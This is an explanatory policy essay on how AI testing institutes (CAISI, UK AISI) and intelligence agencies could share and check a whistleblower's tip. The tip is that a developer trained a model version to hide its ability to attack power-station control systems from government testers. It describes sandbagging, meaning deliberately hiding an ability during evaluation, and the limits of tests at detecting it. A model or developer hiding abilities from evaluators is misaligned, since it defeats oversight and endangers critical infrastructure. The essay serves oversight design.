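Suppose an engineer at an American developer tells the FBI that the company's unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations. The engineer says managers gave CAISI a different version, which they had trained to fail at this task. The FBI removes anything that would identify the engineer and passes the tip to CAISI.

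In a second version of the story, the engineer talks to a British intelligence agency, which tells UK AISI. With the agency's permission, UK AISI passes the tip to CAISI, which has closer ties to the company.

Under a one-way rule, CAISI receives the tip and does not reply. Under a two-way rule, it replies "found", "not found" or "could not check", and can ask a follow-up question.

| Case | What the testers learn | What the agency learns | What the developer learns |
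|---|---|---|---|
| At home, one-way | CAISI learns its test result | The FBI learns nothing unless CAISI issues a warning | What CAISI asked for and found |
| At home, two-way | CAISI learns its test result and may get better leads | The FBI learns whether the test supported its informant | The same, and perhaps that it has an informant |
| Across borders, one-way | CAISI learns its test result; UK AISI learns only what its own tests show | The British agency learns only what UK AISI may tell it | That testers in two countries may be asking about the same danger |
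| Across borders, two-way | Both learn whether CAISI found the ability | The British agency can learn the answer through UK AISI | The same, and that CAISI wants to tell Britain, if the company's consent is required |

CAISI would first ask several developers to keep their logs and old versions of their models, so that the request didn't point to one company. It would then ask this developer for the version its own staff use. Extra training can sometimes restore an ability that a model has learned to hide, so CAISI would also want permission to try that. The company could refuse, because its cooperation is voluntary, and a refusal would be suspicious but wouldn't prove the tip.

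A clean test result wouldn't disprove a tip that a model has a hidden ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 such tips are true and that CAISI's tests detect a hidden ability half the time. The tests would confirm 100 of the true tips and find nothing in the other 900 cases, including 100 where the tip was true. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a tip was right from 20% to about 11%. CAISI should say how likely its test was to find the ability, so that nobody reads "not found" as "false".

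If the test found the ability, CAISI would have to warn the people who protect power stations, and the FBI would probably hear about it even under the one-way rule. The FBI would not hear about tests that didn't find the ability, so it would learn only when an informant was right and could come to trust a bad one.

The two-way rule corrects this and can improve the next test. If CAISI reports that it found nothing, the FBI can ask the engineer which version of the model CAISI should request. But if only ten employees know that version's name, using it in a request could expose the engineer. The FBI knows more about the danger to its source, so it should decide whether CAISI may use the name.

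The developer doesn't see the tip in any of these cases. Before drawing a conclusion, CAISI should at least show the developer the test result and let it respond. If a competitor invented the tip, a fair test gives the developer some chance to clear itself, though given the numbers, one clean result won't remove all suspicion.

The British case is harder, because by passing on the tip Britain would reveal to Washington that it has a source inside an American company. If CAISI sends nothing back, Britain will have taken that risk and still not know whether to protect its own power stations. UK AISI could ask the company directly for the hidden version, but the company might first consult the White House, which has asked developers to withhold models from British testers before. Rost notes that if the company refused, nothing would require anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

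A two-way agreement between CAISI and UK AISI would solve much of this problem if it allowed CAISI to send a short safety warning without the company's consent. Britain would learn that the danger was real without receiving the model or the method of attack. The agreement could also forbid CAISI from looking for the British source, though Britain would have to trust the rest of the American government to respect the ban.

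Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if Britain reported a banned training run at an American company, the technical body would have to pass the tip to both the American and Chinese governments. The American government could then look for the informant, and China would learn which company might be worth spying on before anyone had checked the claim. An inspection would also need American approval, because the council that authorises inspections decides by consensus and the United States is a member. A British agency with an informant to protect might therefore not report the training run.
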